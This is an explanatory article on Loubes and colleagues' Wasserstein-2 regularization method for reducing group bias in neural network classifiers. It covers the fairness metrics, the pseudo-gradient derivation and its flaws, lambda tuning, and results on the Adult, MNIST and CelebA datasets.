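# Jean-Michel Loubes on Wasserstein regularization to reduce bias in neural network classifiers

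## Classifier bias and the distance between two groups' scores

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of census data, into a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 becomes a positive prediction. If scores run lower for women than for men, women tend to receive fewer positive predictions, whatever the reason for the gap. *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization* (Risser, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2022) proposes a correction during training, which adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The penalty grows with the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two groups' distributions of scores or, in a variant, of errors. This distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

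The four authors are Laurent Risser, Alberto González-Sanz, Quentin Vincenot and Jean-Michel Loubes.

### Loubes and the history of the paper

Loubes is a statistician in Toulouse. According to a biography from BCAM, the Basque Center for Applied Mathematics, he earned his doctorate at Université Toulouse III in 2001, held research posts at Paris-Sud and Montpellier, and became a professor in Toulouse in 2007. On his home page, Loubes (2025) says he is on leave from the professorship to be a research director at INRIA, the French national institute for digital research. He works on auditing AI models for bias and robustness, belongs to the standards bodies' group on AI regulation, and says he is the scientific lead of REGALIA, an INRIA team. It is unclear whether the team is still active, because its entry in RNSR, the French register of research units, *REGALIA Régulation de l'Intelligence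 Artificielle* (2025), lists Loubes as the contact and 2025 as the year of creation but marks the unit as closed.

In the keynote abstract *Towards Compliance of AI Algorithms*, Loubes (2024) called optimal transport "a natural framework" for algorithmic bias, from measuring it to mitigating it. The reasoning is clearer in the slides *(Deep) Machine Learning Algorithms Bias & Explainability Challenges for Regulation*, where Loubes and Risser treat fairness in terms of the statistical dependence between the predictions and a sensitive variable S, such as gender or age, that splits people into two groups, S = 0 and S = 1. If the predictions do not depend on S, they have the same distribution in both groups. A transport distance measures how far a classifier is from that state, so training that shrinks the distance moves the classifier towards it.

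The slides also show that deleting the attribute does not solve the problem. When Loubes and Risser removed sex from the Adult dataset of US census records, the disparity between men and women did not change, because other columns correlate with sex.

The paper went through a long revision. In August 2019, Risser, Vincenot and colleagues (2019) presented the method in *Using Wasserstein-2 regularization to ensure fair decisions with Neural-Network classifiers* and tested it on synthetic data and the Adult dataset. Nicolas Couellan was the third author. By November 2021, when Risser and colleagues posted the last preprint version, the title had changed and Couellan was no longer an author. González-Sanz, a doctoral student under Loubes's chair at ANITI, the Toulouse institute for artificial intelligence, had joined. The paper also focused more on images, with tests that included handwritten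 digits and faces. The *Journal of Mathematical Imaging and Vision* published it in 2022.

### Where the bias comes from

Risser and colleagues cite a test of commercial face recognition services as a familiar example of bias. One service, Face++, was 99.3% accurate on male politicians but 78.7% accurate on female ones, and about 95.9% of its errors were on women. The researchers trace such gaps to three causes.

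A classifier may be biased because its training labels are biased. It learns to imitate past decisions, so if inexperienced annotators, a skewed labelling program or a prejudiced institution made those decisions, it is likely to repeat the errors, although nobody intended it to. A neural network can also be biased because it overfits or underfits one group while fitting everyone else well, and then performs differently on new members of that group.

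Confounding is subtler and occurs when the members of a group share a property with examples from the opposite class. In a well-known case, a classifier mistook huskies for wolves whenever there was snow in the picture, because the wolves in its training photographs mostly stood in snow. In images, the confounder is usually a set of pixels whose role nobody foresaw. Loubes and Risser give the example of a blue shade in some satellite images that makes it harder for a classifier to tell roads from rivers.

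The appropriate notion of fairness depends on the cause of the bias. If past prejudice has shaped the labels, they are a poor standard for judging predictions, and one may want equal rates of positive predictions across groups regardless of the labels. Equal error rates are a more sensible aim when the labels are sound and the classifier just fits one group better than another.

### Measures of bias

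Write $f(x)$ for the score of a person $x$, $\hat Y$ for the prediction (1 if $f(x) > 0.5$, otherwise 0) and $Y$ for the true label. Statistical parity means equal rates of positive predictions in both groups, whatever the true labels:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 0) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 1).$$

Real classifiers rarely reach exact equality, so practitioners use a ratio, the disparate impact (DI), which divides the lower group's rate by the higher group's:

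$$DI = \frac{\min_s P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = s)}{\max_s P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = s)}.$$

A value of 1 means parity, and 0.8 is a common threshold for acceptable disparity. At that threshold, if half of the men receive a positive prediction, at least 40% of the women must receive one.

Statistical parity takes no account of who deserves the positive prediction. A bank that lends to the 30% of men most likely to repay, and to a random 30% of women, satisfies it perfectly. Equalized odds rules this out, because it requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

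$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 0, Y = y) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 1, Y = y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

A classifier that predicts by coin flip passes both tests, so Risser and colleagues consider a fair classifier worth having only if its accuracy stays reasonably close to 1. Everything that follows involves a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

### Why not train on disparate impact directly?

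Loubes and his co-authors find these measures powerful and easy to interpret for detecting unfair rules, but object to using them in training. A network learns by gradient descent. At each step, the training program works out how a tiny change in each score would alter the loss, and adjusts the network's parameters accordingly. DI stays constant while scores move on one side of 0.5, and jumps when a score crosses it. Scores of 0.499 and 0.501 are nearly identical, yet the first counts as a rejection and the second as an acceptance. DI's slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the parameters.

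One way around the problem is to compare the two groups' mean scores. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) note in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* that earlier researchers often required only that these means be equal. This requirement is smooth but weak. If everyone in one group scores 0.45, while half of the other group scores 0.1 and half 0.8, both means are 0.45, but the rates of positive predictions are 0% and 50%. A penalty that compares the groups' whole score distributions avoids this weakness.

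### The Wasserstein-2 distance

Let $Q_0(t)$ be the score below which a share $t$ of group 0 falls, and $Q_1(t)$ the same for group 1. These are the quantiles: $Q_0(0.5)$, for instance, is the median score of group 0. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the integral of the squared gaps between matching quantiles,

$$W_2^2 = \int_0^1 \big[\,Q_0(t) - Q_1(t)\,\big]^2 \, dt .$$

For two groups of equal size, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the average squared gap between their scores when the scores are paired in order, from lowest to highest. For example, four people in group 0 might score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and four people in group 1 might score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9.

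| Rank | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.18, so the squared distance is 0.18 / 4 = 0.045 and the distance is about 0.21. The top pair alone contributes half of the total because squaring gives large gaps more weight. One in four people in group 0 scores above 0.5, compared with two in four in group 1, so DI is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, well below the 0.8 threshold.

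If the third score in group 0 rises from 0.4 to 0.49, DI stays at 0.5, while the squared distance falls from 0.045 to about 0.038. A further small increase, to 0.51, raises DI to 1, while the squared distance falls only to 0.037. The distance can guide training because it falls throughout, whereas DI changes only when the score crosses the threshold.

When the distance is zero, the two distributions are identical, so the groups have equal rates of positive predictions at every threshold, not only at 0.5. Jiang and colleagues named this condition strong demographic parity. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) contains the same equivalence for the Wasserstein-2 distance. The condition is useful in practice because a bank or an employer may change the threshold long after training.

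The best-known alternative to the Wasserstein distance for comparing distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_x p(x) \log \left(p(x)/q(x)\right)$. It is infinite whenever $p$ puts weight on a value to which $q$ gives none, which often happens with samples of scores. In the example, nobody in group 1 scores exactly 0.1 and nobody in group 0 scores 0.9, so the divergence between the raw samples is infinite in both directions. An infinite divergence also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. If group 0 scores 0.1 and 0.2, the divergence is infinite whether group 1 scores 0.3 and 0.4 or 0.8 and 0.9, whereas the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.04 in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

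Risser and colleagues also note that Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric and hence not a true distance. They say the same of total variation, another common measure, but total variation is symmetric. It does have the overlap problem, because it equals its maximum of 1 for any two samples with no value in common.

### Repairs before, during and after training

Researchers can address a classifier's bias by changing the data before training, the loss during training, or the scores afterwards. They had tried optimal transport at all three stages by the time the first preprint appeared, and Loubes had worked on changing the data.

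With Eustasio del Barrio, Fabrice Gamboa and Paula Gordaliza, he studied how to alter the inputs so that no classifier could tell the groups apart. One practical reason they gave in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) is that many companies find changes to their model too intrusive or cannot make them. Their method moves both groups' data onto a common distribution, the Wasserstein barycenter. For a single feature and groups of equal weight, its quantiles are the averages of the two groups' quantiles, so the four-person samples above would both become 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75. Any classifier trained on fully repaired data has a DI of 1, but the repair loses information. Under a smoothness assumption, they proved an upper bound on the added error that grows with how far the data are moved, and the barycenter minimizes this bound.

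Partial repair, which moves the data only part of the way toward a common distribution, can still reveal which group a person belongs to. For example, if a feature is spread evenly between 2 and 3 in one group and between −3 and −2 in the other, moving the data 80% of the way cuts the Wasserstein distance to a fifth of its original value. But the two ranges only just touch, so the feature still identifies a person's group. del Barrio and colleagues therefore proposed Random Repair, which uses a weighted coin flip to decide whether to replace each person's data completely or leave it unchanged. Research on data repair continues, for example in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025).

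Jiang and colleagues applied the Wasserstein-1 distance to the scores. It averages the gaps rather than their squares, and in the example it is 0.2. They proved that this distance equals the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It is also the expected share of predictions that flip when one group's scores move onto the other's. Shifting both groups' scores to their Wasserstein-1 barycenter after training therefore equalizes them with the fewest changed predictions on average. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance has no such direct interpretation, which makes a penalty of 0.045 harder to explain to a regulator.

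The Wasserstein distance is mathematically convenient for regression, where the output is a quantity rather than a yes or no. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), the optimal fair predictor maps each group's predictions to a Wasserstein-2 barycenter, and the trade-off between fairness and accuracy has an exact formula. Keeping a fraction $\alpha$ of the original unfairness multiplies the accuracy loss from full fairness by $(1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2$, so keeping a quarter of the unfairness avoids three quarters of the loss.

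The method of Risser and colleagues belongs to the middle group, the repairs made during training. They describe Jiang and colleagues' work as post-processing, but Jiang and colleagues also added a Wasserstein-1 penalty to the training of logistic regression, a simpler kind of classifier, so transport penalties were not new in 2019. Risser and colleagues contributed a way to use one with neural networks of any architecture, through an approximate rule, the pseudo-gradient, for how the penalty should adjust each score.

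Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the Wasserstein-1 method, described the result in *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* (2020) as an efficient penalty for nonlinear classifiers with a binary sensitive variable. Their own penalty also handles regression and more than two groups.

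## How the penalty changes training

Risser and colleagues train the network to minimize

$$R(\theta) + \lambda\, W_2^2(\mu_{\theta,0}, \mu_{\theta,1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $R$ for the ordinary training loss, and $\mu_{\theta,0}$ and $\mu_{\theta,1}$ for the two groups' distributions of scores. The weight lambda ($\lambda$) sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss, and at $\lambda = 0$ training proceeds as usual. In their experiments $R$ is the mean squared error, the average of $(f(x_i) - y_i)^2$, but any loss with a derivative in the scores would do, including cross-entropy, the more common choice for classifiers.

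The prediction penalty works with any architecture because it enters training only through the scores. For a squared error, the derivative of the ordinary loss with respect to a score is $2(f(x_i) - y_i)$, and the penalty adds a second term to it. The training program then passes these sums back through the layers to compute how to change each parameter, a procedure called backpropagation. Training requires each person's group, but the trained network can make predictions without it.

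### One update

A single update of the network goes as follows.

1. The program draws a mini-batch and computes its scores, keeping the intermediate results that backpropagation will need.
2. It computes scores for further training examples from both groups, this time without keeping the intermediate results.
3. From these scores it estimates each group's cumulative distribution, $H_0$ and $H_1$. The value $H_0(0.6)$, for instance, is the share of group 0 that scores below 0.6. The program stores these shares on a grid of evenly spaced values between the lowest and the highest score.
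4. For each score in the mini-batch, it looks up the share of the person's own group that scores lower, then finds the score in the other group that has the same share below it. This is the score's match.
5. It turns the gap between the score and its match into a push, using the pseudo-gradient.
6. It adds lambda times the push to the ordinary derivative, backpropagates the sum and updates the parameters.

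Step 2 takes much more computation than the lookups. Finding the right cell in a grid of $J$ cells takes about $\log_2 J$ comparisons, and linear interpolation then gives the match.

### Why the program needs extra predictions

A mini-batch is too small to show how a whole group scores. Risser and colleagues used mini-batches of 50 people for the Adult census data, which has about twice as many men as women, so a typical mini-batch contains about 17 women. When the share of women below some score is estimated from 17 women, the standard error is up to 0.12. The program could easily place the median woman at the 38th or 62nd percentile and match her with the wrong man.

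Small samples also make the groups look further apart than they are. Suppose both groups' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true distance is zero. Two random samples of $n$ scores each still have an average squared distance of $1/(3(n+1))$. For 16 scores per group, that is about 0.02, nearly half of the 0.045 in the four-score example. For 1,000, it is about 0.0003.

In their experiment on faces, Risser and colleagues therefore added 8,000 extra predictions to each mini-batch of 2,000. The extra scores only help to estimate the distributions. The program never backpropagates through them, so they take up little memory, but computing them takes time. In *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers*, Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues (2023) describe a scheme that needs fewer extra predictions, which they credit to the earlier paper.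 The program draws $m$ extra examples from each group and pools them with the mini-batch, so even a rare group contributes at least $m$ scores. On images, 16 or 32 per group was often enough, and training took less than twice as long. On job biographies, where they penalized two occupations with $m = 16$, a run took about 70 hours instead of 36.

With so few scores, the matches remain noisy. Some of that noise averages out over thousands of updates, which may be why small samples worked in practice.

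### The pseudo-gradient

Risser and colleagues write their rule as two terms, one for each group. Both reduce to the same form. For a person $i$ in group $s$ whose score has the match $m_i$, the push is

$$g_i = \Delta_\tau\,\frac{f(x_i) - m_i}{n_s\,\big(H_s^{j+1} - H_s^{j}\big)}.$$

Here $\Delta_\tau$ is the constant step size of a grid, and $n_s$ is the number of people in group $s$. $H_s^{j}$ and $H_s^{j+1}$ are the values of the group's cumulative distribution at the two edges of the grid cell that contains the score, so their difference is the share of the group in that cell. If the program estimated $H_s$ from the same $n_s$ people, the denominator is the number of group members in the cell. The push is then the gap to the match, divided by that number and multiplied by a constant.

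Gradient descent moves each score against the sign of its derivative $g_i$, so the penalty raises scores that are below their match, where $g_i$ is negative, and lowers scores that are above it. It does this in both groups at once.

The formula fails if the cell is empty, because the denominator is then zero. Risser and colleagues note that this can't happen as long as the score itself was used to estimate $H_s$. But their printed algorithm estimates the distributions before it draws the mini-batch. Pooling the mini-batch with the extra examples, as Jourdan and colleagues describe, removes the problem.

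An appendix to the paper gives the corresponding rule for the Wasserstein-1 distance, which uses only the sign of the gap. A score 0.01 below its match therefore gets the same push as one 0.3 below, if their cells are equally full. With Wasserstein-2, the push shrinks as the groups' scores get closer.

### How it differs from the exact derivative

Risser and colleagues do not compare their rule with the exact derivative for a finite sample, but the comparison takes only a few lines. For two groups of $n$ people each, the derivative of the squared distance with respect to one score is

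$$\frac{2}{n}\,\big(f(x_i) - m_i\big).$$

In the four-score example, the score 0.6 is matched to 0.9, so its exact derivative is $(2/4) \times (-0.3) = -0.15$. Raising the score by 0.01 lowers the squared distance by about 0.0015, which agrees with this derivative.

This example applies the pseudo-gradient on a coarse grid with cells 0.2 wide, starting at the lowest score, 0.1. In group 0, the scores 0.1 and 0.2 share a cell, while 0.4 and 0.6 each have their own. The last column below shows the pseudo-gradient, rescaled to equal the exact derivative when a score is alone in its cell. For simplicity, it uses the same matches as the exact derivative rather than interpolated ones.

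| Score in group 0 | Match in group 1 | Group 0 scores in the cell | Exact derivative | Pseudo-gradient, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The signs agree, but the weights differ. The scores 0.2 and 0.4 are equally far from their matches, but the pseudo-gradient pushes 0.2 half as hard because another score shares its cell. A cell with a thousand people therefore gets the same total push as a cell with one person if their average gaps are equal.

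How much this matters depends on the grid. If it is so fine that nearly every score has its own cell, the pseudo-gradient is the exact derivative times a constant, which lambda can absorb. With 10,000 scores, cells hold several scores each and the two diverge. A confident network gives most people scores close to 0 or 1, so the sparse cells tend to lie around the 0.5 threshold. The rule would then push hardest, relative to the exact derivative, on the people whose predictions are easiest to flip. That may help to raise disparate impact (DI), although it departs from the stated objective.

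If each score could move independently, small steps along the pseudo-gradient would always shrink the distance, since every push has the right sign. But all the scores in a network depend on the same parameters, so reweighting the pushes changes the direction in which the parameters move, and a small step is no longer guaranteed to shrink the distance. Training also may not settle at a minimum of $R + \lambda W_2^2$.

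### Where the density comes from

Risser and colleagues base their rule on a Gâteaux derivative, which measures how fast a quantity changes when its input moves slightly in a chosen direction. The input in this case is a whole distribution of scores, and a direction is a pattern of adding a little probability in some places and removing it in others. Their Proposition 1 gives the derivative of the squared distance for such a change. When only one group's distribution changes, by a pattern $\alpha$, it is

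$$2\int\!\int_0^x \big(t - T(t)\big)\,dt\;d\alpha(x),$$

where $T(t)$ is the match of the score $t$. The inner integral, with the factor 2, acts as a price for each score $x$, and the derivative is the total price of the probability added minus that of the probability removed.

Each of the $n$ people carries a probability of $1/n$, so changing one person's score from $x$ to $x + \varepsilon$ moves that probability from the old score to the new one. For a small $\varepsilon$, the squared distance between the score and $T(x)$ rises by about $2(x - T(x))\,\varepsilon$. Weighting this by $1/n$ gives a derivative of $(2/n)(x - T(x))$. The exact derivative for sorted samples therefore follows directly from Proposition 1 and doesn't involve a density.

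The pseudo-gradient comes from Proposition 2, which has $(x - T(x))/u(x)$ instead, where $u(x)$ is the density of the group's scores at $x$. The missing factor of 2 is harmless. The density enters when $dt$ in the inner integral is replaced by $d\mu(t)/u(t)$. This is valid because $d\mu(t) = u(t)\,dt$, but differentiating the new integral with respect to $x$ brings back a factor $u(x)$, which cancels the one in the denominator. Proposition 2 keeps the denominator, which looks like a mistake. Up to the factor of 2, its expression is the slope of the penalty with respect to a person's rank in the group, whereas backpropagation requires the slope with respect to the score.

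Jourdan and colleagues, who include Loubes and Risser, repeated the rule unchanged in 2023, and *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) still describes computing the same pseudo-derivatives with the same sampling scheme.

### Sorting the scores instead

Automatic differentiation, available in libraries such as PyTorch, derives gradients from a program's code. Risser and colleagues wrote that it cannot minimize their objective, because the penalty applies to whole distributions and not to a subset of observations. But it can differentiate the distance between two samples. The program sorts each group's scores, pairs them in order, and averages the squared differences. The library tracks where each score moved during sorting and passes the derivative back to that score.

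Rodríguez-Vítores, Lalanne and Loubes (2025) later took this approach in *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients*. They prove an exact formula for the gradient and call it "a straightforward alternative" to the 2022 approximation. The formula also works for groups of different sizes. Suppose group 0 has two people and group 1 has three. The lower scorer in group 0 represents the bottom half of that group, which overlaps with all of the bottom third of group 1 and half of the middle third. The formula compares this person with both, giving the lowest score in group 1 a weight of 2/3 and the middle score a weight of 1/3.

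The derivative does not exist when two scores in the same group are equal, because their order is then ambiguous. Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues advise choosing either order. They point out that researchers had already relied on automatic differentiation in this way in 2018, before the first version of the fairness paper, with satisfactory results.

They wanted the exact formula so that they could apply differential privacy, which adds noise to a computation so its result reveals little about any one person. The amount of noise depends on how much one person's data can change the gradient, and they proved that this influence shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

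Sorting still requires extra predictions because a small mini-batch is a poor sample. The program can sort the extra predictions together with the mini-batch's scores, treating only the extra predictions as constants. This is simpler to implement than the pseudo-gradient and follows the stated objective more closely.

The public code, *Train neural networks classifiers with Wasserstein-2 regularization to reduce algorithmic bias*, uses the original approach. It contains the core PyTorch functions and a notebook that explains them. The penalty, named FairLoss in the code, relies on functions outside PyTorch's automatic differentiation. The developers tested it only on a CPU, but the network and the mini-batch can still be on a GPU. They used PyTorch 1.3.1, released in 2019, so users of current versions may have to adapt the code.

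### Choosing lambda

Useful values of lambda in the experiments ranged from about 0.00002 for handwritten digits to about 0.005 for faces. The size of the pseudo-gradient depends on the grid and on the number of scores in each cell, so a value that suits one set-up is a poor guide to the right value for another.

Risser and colleagues propose a way to find the right scale automatically. The program first trains for several epochs, or passes through the data, with lambda at zero. It then compares the average derivative of the ordinary loss, $d_R$, with that of the penalty, $d_W$, and sets

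$$\lambda = \alpha\,\frac{d_R}{d_W},$$

with $\alpha$ typically between 0.1 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the two terms push about equally hard on average.

For the prediction penalty, the program can also adjust $\alpha$ at the start of each epoch. On the Adult data, it multiplied $\alpha$ by 0.9 if accuracy was below 0.75, and by 1.1 if accuracy was high enough but DI was below 0.85. DI can't guide the individual scores, but it can be used this way to adjust $\alpha$, which governs the trade-off. Loubes and his coauthors report that $\alpha$ settled at satisfactory values when the network could learn to predict well enough, and otherwise shrank to zero.

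The accuracy floor was a weak safeguard, however. Only 24% of the people in the training data earn more than $50,000, so a classifier that predicts nobody does is right about 76% of the time and passes. A floor should at least exceed that accuracy.

### The error penalty

The second variant compares the groups' distributions of squared errors, $(f(x_i) - y_i)^2$, instead of their distributions of scores. The program matches each person's squared error to the other group's squared error at the same quantile and computes the push on the error as before. By the chain rule, it then multiplies this push by $2(f(x_i) - y_i)$ to get the push on the score. Both variants take about the same amount of computation.

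The error penalty can push a score away from the correct answer. For example, a person with a true label of 1 and a score of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01. If the match in the other group has a squared error of 0.16, the penalty pushes the person's score down to increase the smaller error. The ordinary loss pushes the score back up, and lambda determines which effect is stronger.

Risser and colleagues present this variant as a way towards equalized odds. They define an index, the disparate mean squared error, which for yes-or-no predictions is the lower group's error rate divided by the higher group's. It is straightforward to show, they write, that the index equals 1 whenever equalized odds holds. This is not true in general. If $p$ is the share of a group whose true label is positive, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates, its error rate is

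$$p\,(1 - TPR) + (1 - p)\,FPR.$$

Suppose both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, so that equalized odds holds exactly. If 10% of one group and 50% of the other have a positive label, the error rates are 0.11 and 0.15, and the index is about 0.73. Under equalized odds, the error rates agree only if the groups have the same share of positive labels or if the true and false positive rates add up to 1. In the Adult data, men have positive labels more often than women, so pushing their error rates together can move a classifier away from equalized odds.

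A penalty of zero does not guarantee that men and women face the same kinds of error. When the two groups' squared errors have the same distribution, their error rates are equal, because a prediction is wrong when its squared error exceeds 0.25. But squaring removes the sign of the error, so a creditworthy woman with a score of 0.3 and an uncreditworthy man with a score of 0.7 both have a squared error of 0.49. A bank could turn down a fifth of its creditworthy women and lend to a fifth of its uncreditworthy men, and the penalty could still be zero.

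Equal error rates are a reasonable aim in their own right. Loubes and his coauthors give the example of a manufacturer that has to guarantee the same accuracy under different conditions. Their paper contains a better tool for equalized odds. They suggest applying the prediction penalty only to people whose true label is 1 to bring the true positive rates together, and only to people whose true label is 0 to bring the true negative rates together. Using both penalties at once would target equalized odds directly, and if both reached zero, equalized odds would hold at every threshold. Jourdan and colleagues used the version for true positives when they extended the method to many occupations.

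## What the experiments found

The penalty narrowed the gap between groups on all four datasets discussed here. Accuracy barely fell on handwritten digits. On faces, it fell slightly for a moderate gain in fairness and sharply for larger gains. Some results are better supported than others because they come from repeated training runs rather than a single one.

### Income in the Adult census data

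The Adult dataset describes 45,222 people with 14 variables, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The sensitive variable is gender. Risser and colleagues trained their network on a random 75% of the people and tested it on the rest. The network had three hidden layers and trained for 100 epochs while the automatic rule adjusted lambda.

Loubes and his colleagues compared a neural network trained with the Wasserstein penalty to the same network without it and to four versions of logistic regression. One version was plain, and another had a Wasserstein-1 penalty modelled on the work of Jiang and colleagues. The other two used constraints that Zafar and colleagues published in 2017: ZFA, which favours a high disparate impact (DI), and ZFN, which targets false negatives.

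| Method | Accuracy | DI | True positive rate, women / men | False positive rate, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.05 / 0.18 |
| Plain network | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.64 / 0.73 | 0.05 / 0.20 |
| ZFN | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| Penalized network | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
| ZFA | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.39 |
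| Logistic regression, Wasserstein-1 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.44 / 0.40 |

The Wasserstein penalty raised disparate impact (DI) from 0.37 to 0.68, short of the 0.8 threshold, and lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.78. Always answering "no" scores about 0.76, only two points less, and the two methods with a DI near 1 do worse than that.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of performance here because the penalized network identified many more of the high earners. True and false positives both increased among men and women. The average of the true positive and true negative rates, which weights both classes equally, rose from about 0.77 to 0.80 for men and from about 0.80 to 0.82 for women.

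Lowering the plain network's threshold below 0.5 would also have produced more positive predictions in both groups and might have raised DI, but Risser and colleagues don't report that comparison. A lower threshold probably wouldn't have reproduced the whole result, because women's false positive rate quadrupled while men's rose by only a quarter. The gap between men's and women's false positive rates shrank from 0.15 to 0.05, and the gap between their true positive rates shrank from 0.09 to 0.02.

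Nearly all of the lost accuracy was in predictions for women. Of all the people in the data, 24% have a positive label, and the share is lower among women. The higher true positive rate therefore added at most 0.19 × 0.24, or about 5 points, to women's accuracy, while the higher false positive rate removed at least 0.15 × 0.76, or about 11 points, for a net loss of at least 6 or 7 points. The same calculation for men gives a change of at most about one point in either direction.

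The closest competing method is ZFN. Risser and colleagues prefer their own network because ZFN misses more than half of the high earners in both groups, even though they describe its constraint as favouring few false negatives. But ZFN comes slightly closer to equalized odds, with gaps of 0.01 for true positives and 0.03 for false positives. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed high earner is compared with a false positive.

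The table also gives only one value per method, with no spread over repeated splits. ZFA and ZFN ran with default parameters, and each method appears at a single point of its trade-off, so a weaker constraint might have placed ZFA or the Wasserstein-1 regression between the extremes. The penalized network may not have converged. If its training figures resembled the test figures, DI was still below the tuning rule's target of 0.85, so the rule was still increasing the penalty when training stopped.

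### Handwritten digits with corrupted labels

In the second experiment, Risser and colleagues created the bias themselves. They trained a small convolutional network to tell whether a digit was 5 or higher, using 20,000 training images and 8,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They assigned each image to one of two groups with equal probability and turned the images in group 0 upside down. With correct labels, the network was right on 97.4% of the test images.

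They then corrupted the training labels in group 0 only, in one of two ways.

- In the semi-random scheme, they gave 65% of the sevens a negative label.
- In the separate-treatment scheme, they first trained the network briefly on correct labels. They then gave a negative label to the 30% of high digits with the lowest scores, much as a strict examiner might fail one group's borderline candidates.

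Sevens make up about a fifth of the high digits, so the semi-random scheme removes about 13% of group 0's positive labels. A network that learns the corrupted labels perfectly should therefore have a DI of about 0.87, which is what the plain network had on the training data.

| Semi-random scheme | Plain network | Lambda = 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|
| Training DI | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Training accuracy, group 0 / group 1 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
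| Test DI | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Test accuracy, group 0 / group 1 | 0.92 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.95 |
| Test true positive rate, group 0 / group 1 | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.93 |

With Wasserstein regularization, disparate impact on the test set rose from 0.86 to 0.96, while accuracy averaged over the two groups stayed at about 0.94. Most of the gain came from high digits in group 0 that the unregularized network had learned to reject. The true positive rate fell by three percentage points in group 1, whose labels were all correct.

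The training accuracies suggest how this happened. About 6.5% of group 0's training labels are wrong, so a network that recognized every digit correctly would match 93.5% of the labels. The plain network matched all of them, so it had memorized the errors. The penalized network matched 94%. The penalty pushes group 0's scores up, and the sevens are probably the easiest to raise because a third of them still have a positive label. But training accuracy in group 1 also fell, to 96%, so the penalty did more than undo the corruption.

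Under both schemes, DI rose gradually as lambda increased to 0.00002, but beyond that the network lost much of its accuracy. Risser and colleagues report a small improvement in accuracy for the semi-random scheme and no loss for separate treatment. They trained nine classifiers under each scheme, but it is unclear whether that means nine in total or nine for each value of lambda. The detailed figures in the table come from just two networks.

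This is the most favourable case for the method. The test labels are correct, so a network scores higher if it ignores the corruption. The groups were assigned by coin flip, so they have the same true rate of high digits, and a perfect classifier would have a DI close to 1. A network can therefore become fairer and more accurate at the same time. In the Adult data the two goals conflict, because a classifier that reproduced every label would also reproduce the difference between men and women.

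### Attractiveness and age in photographs

CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Risser and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, to predict the label "attractive", with "young" as the sensitive variable. People labeled young outnumber the others by about 3.5 to 1. The "attractive" label records the annotators' taste, which may depend on age, but they were consistent enough for the network trained without regularization to be right more than 84% of the time.

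As lambda rose to about 0.0055, both penalties made the results fairer and had similar effects. DI reached about 0.6 with little loss of accuracy but exceeded 0.8 only with a large loss. Equal accuracy was easier to achieve than equal rates of positive predictions. With the error penalty and lambda above 0.005, accuracy was almost the same for young and older people.

Risser and colleagues recommend values of lambda between 0.0035 and 0.0055, but results with the prediction penalty became unstable above 0.005. Some networks then behaved as if lambda were about 0.0045. Others had a mean squared error above 0.2, with a DI either above 0.8 or about 0.3. The paper defines mean squared error on the yes-or-no predictions, so if the plots follow that definition, these less accurate networks got more than a fifth of their predictions wrong. With the error penalty, lambda values above 0.006 gave results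 like those of the plain network, and values above 0.0085 gave erratic ones.

Appendix D of the paper tracks the effect of the prediction penalty during training, and the results are less favourable. The plain network's DI settled near 0.25. As lambda rose from 0.001 to 0.005, DI approached 0.4, below the 0.6 in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Even 0.6 is below the usual threshold of 0.8.

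In the training curves, accuracy and DI began to oscillate once the network started to overfit at lambda values of 0.004 and 0.005, and even earlier at 0.006. Risser and colleagues conclude that the penalty had become too strong relative to the ordinary loss. One likely reason is that the derivative of the squared error approaches zero as the network memorizes its training labels, while the gap between the groups remains. The same lambda then has more influence than it did at the start.

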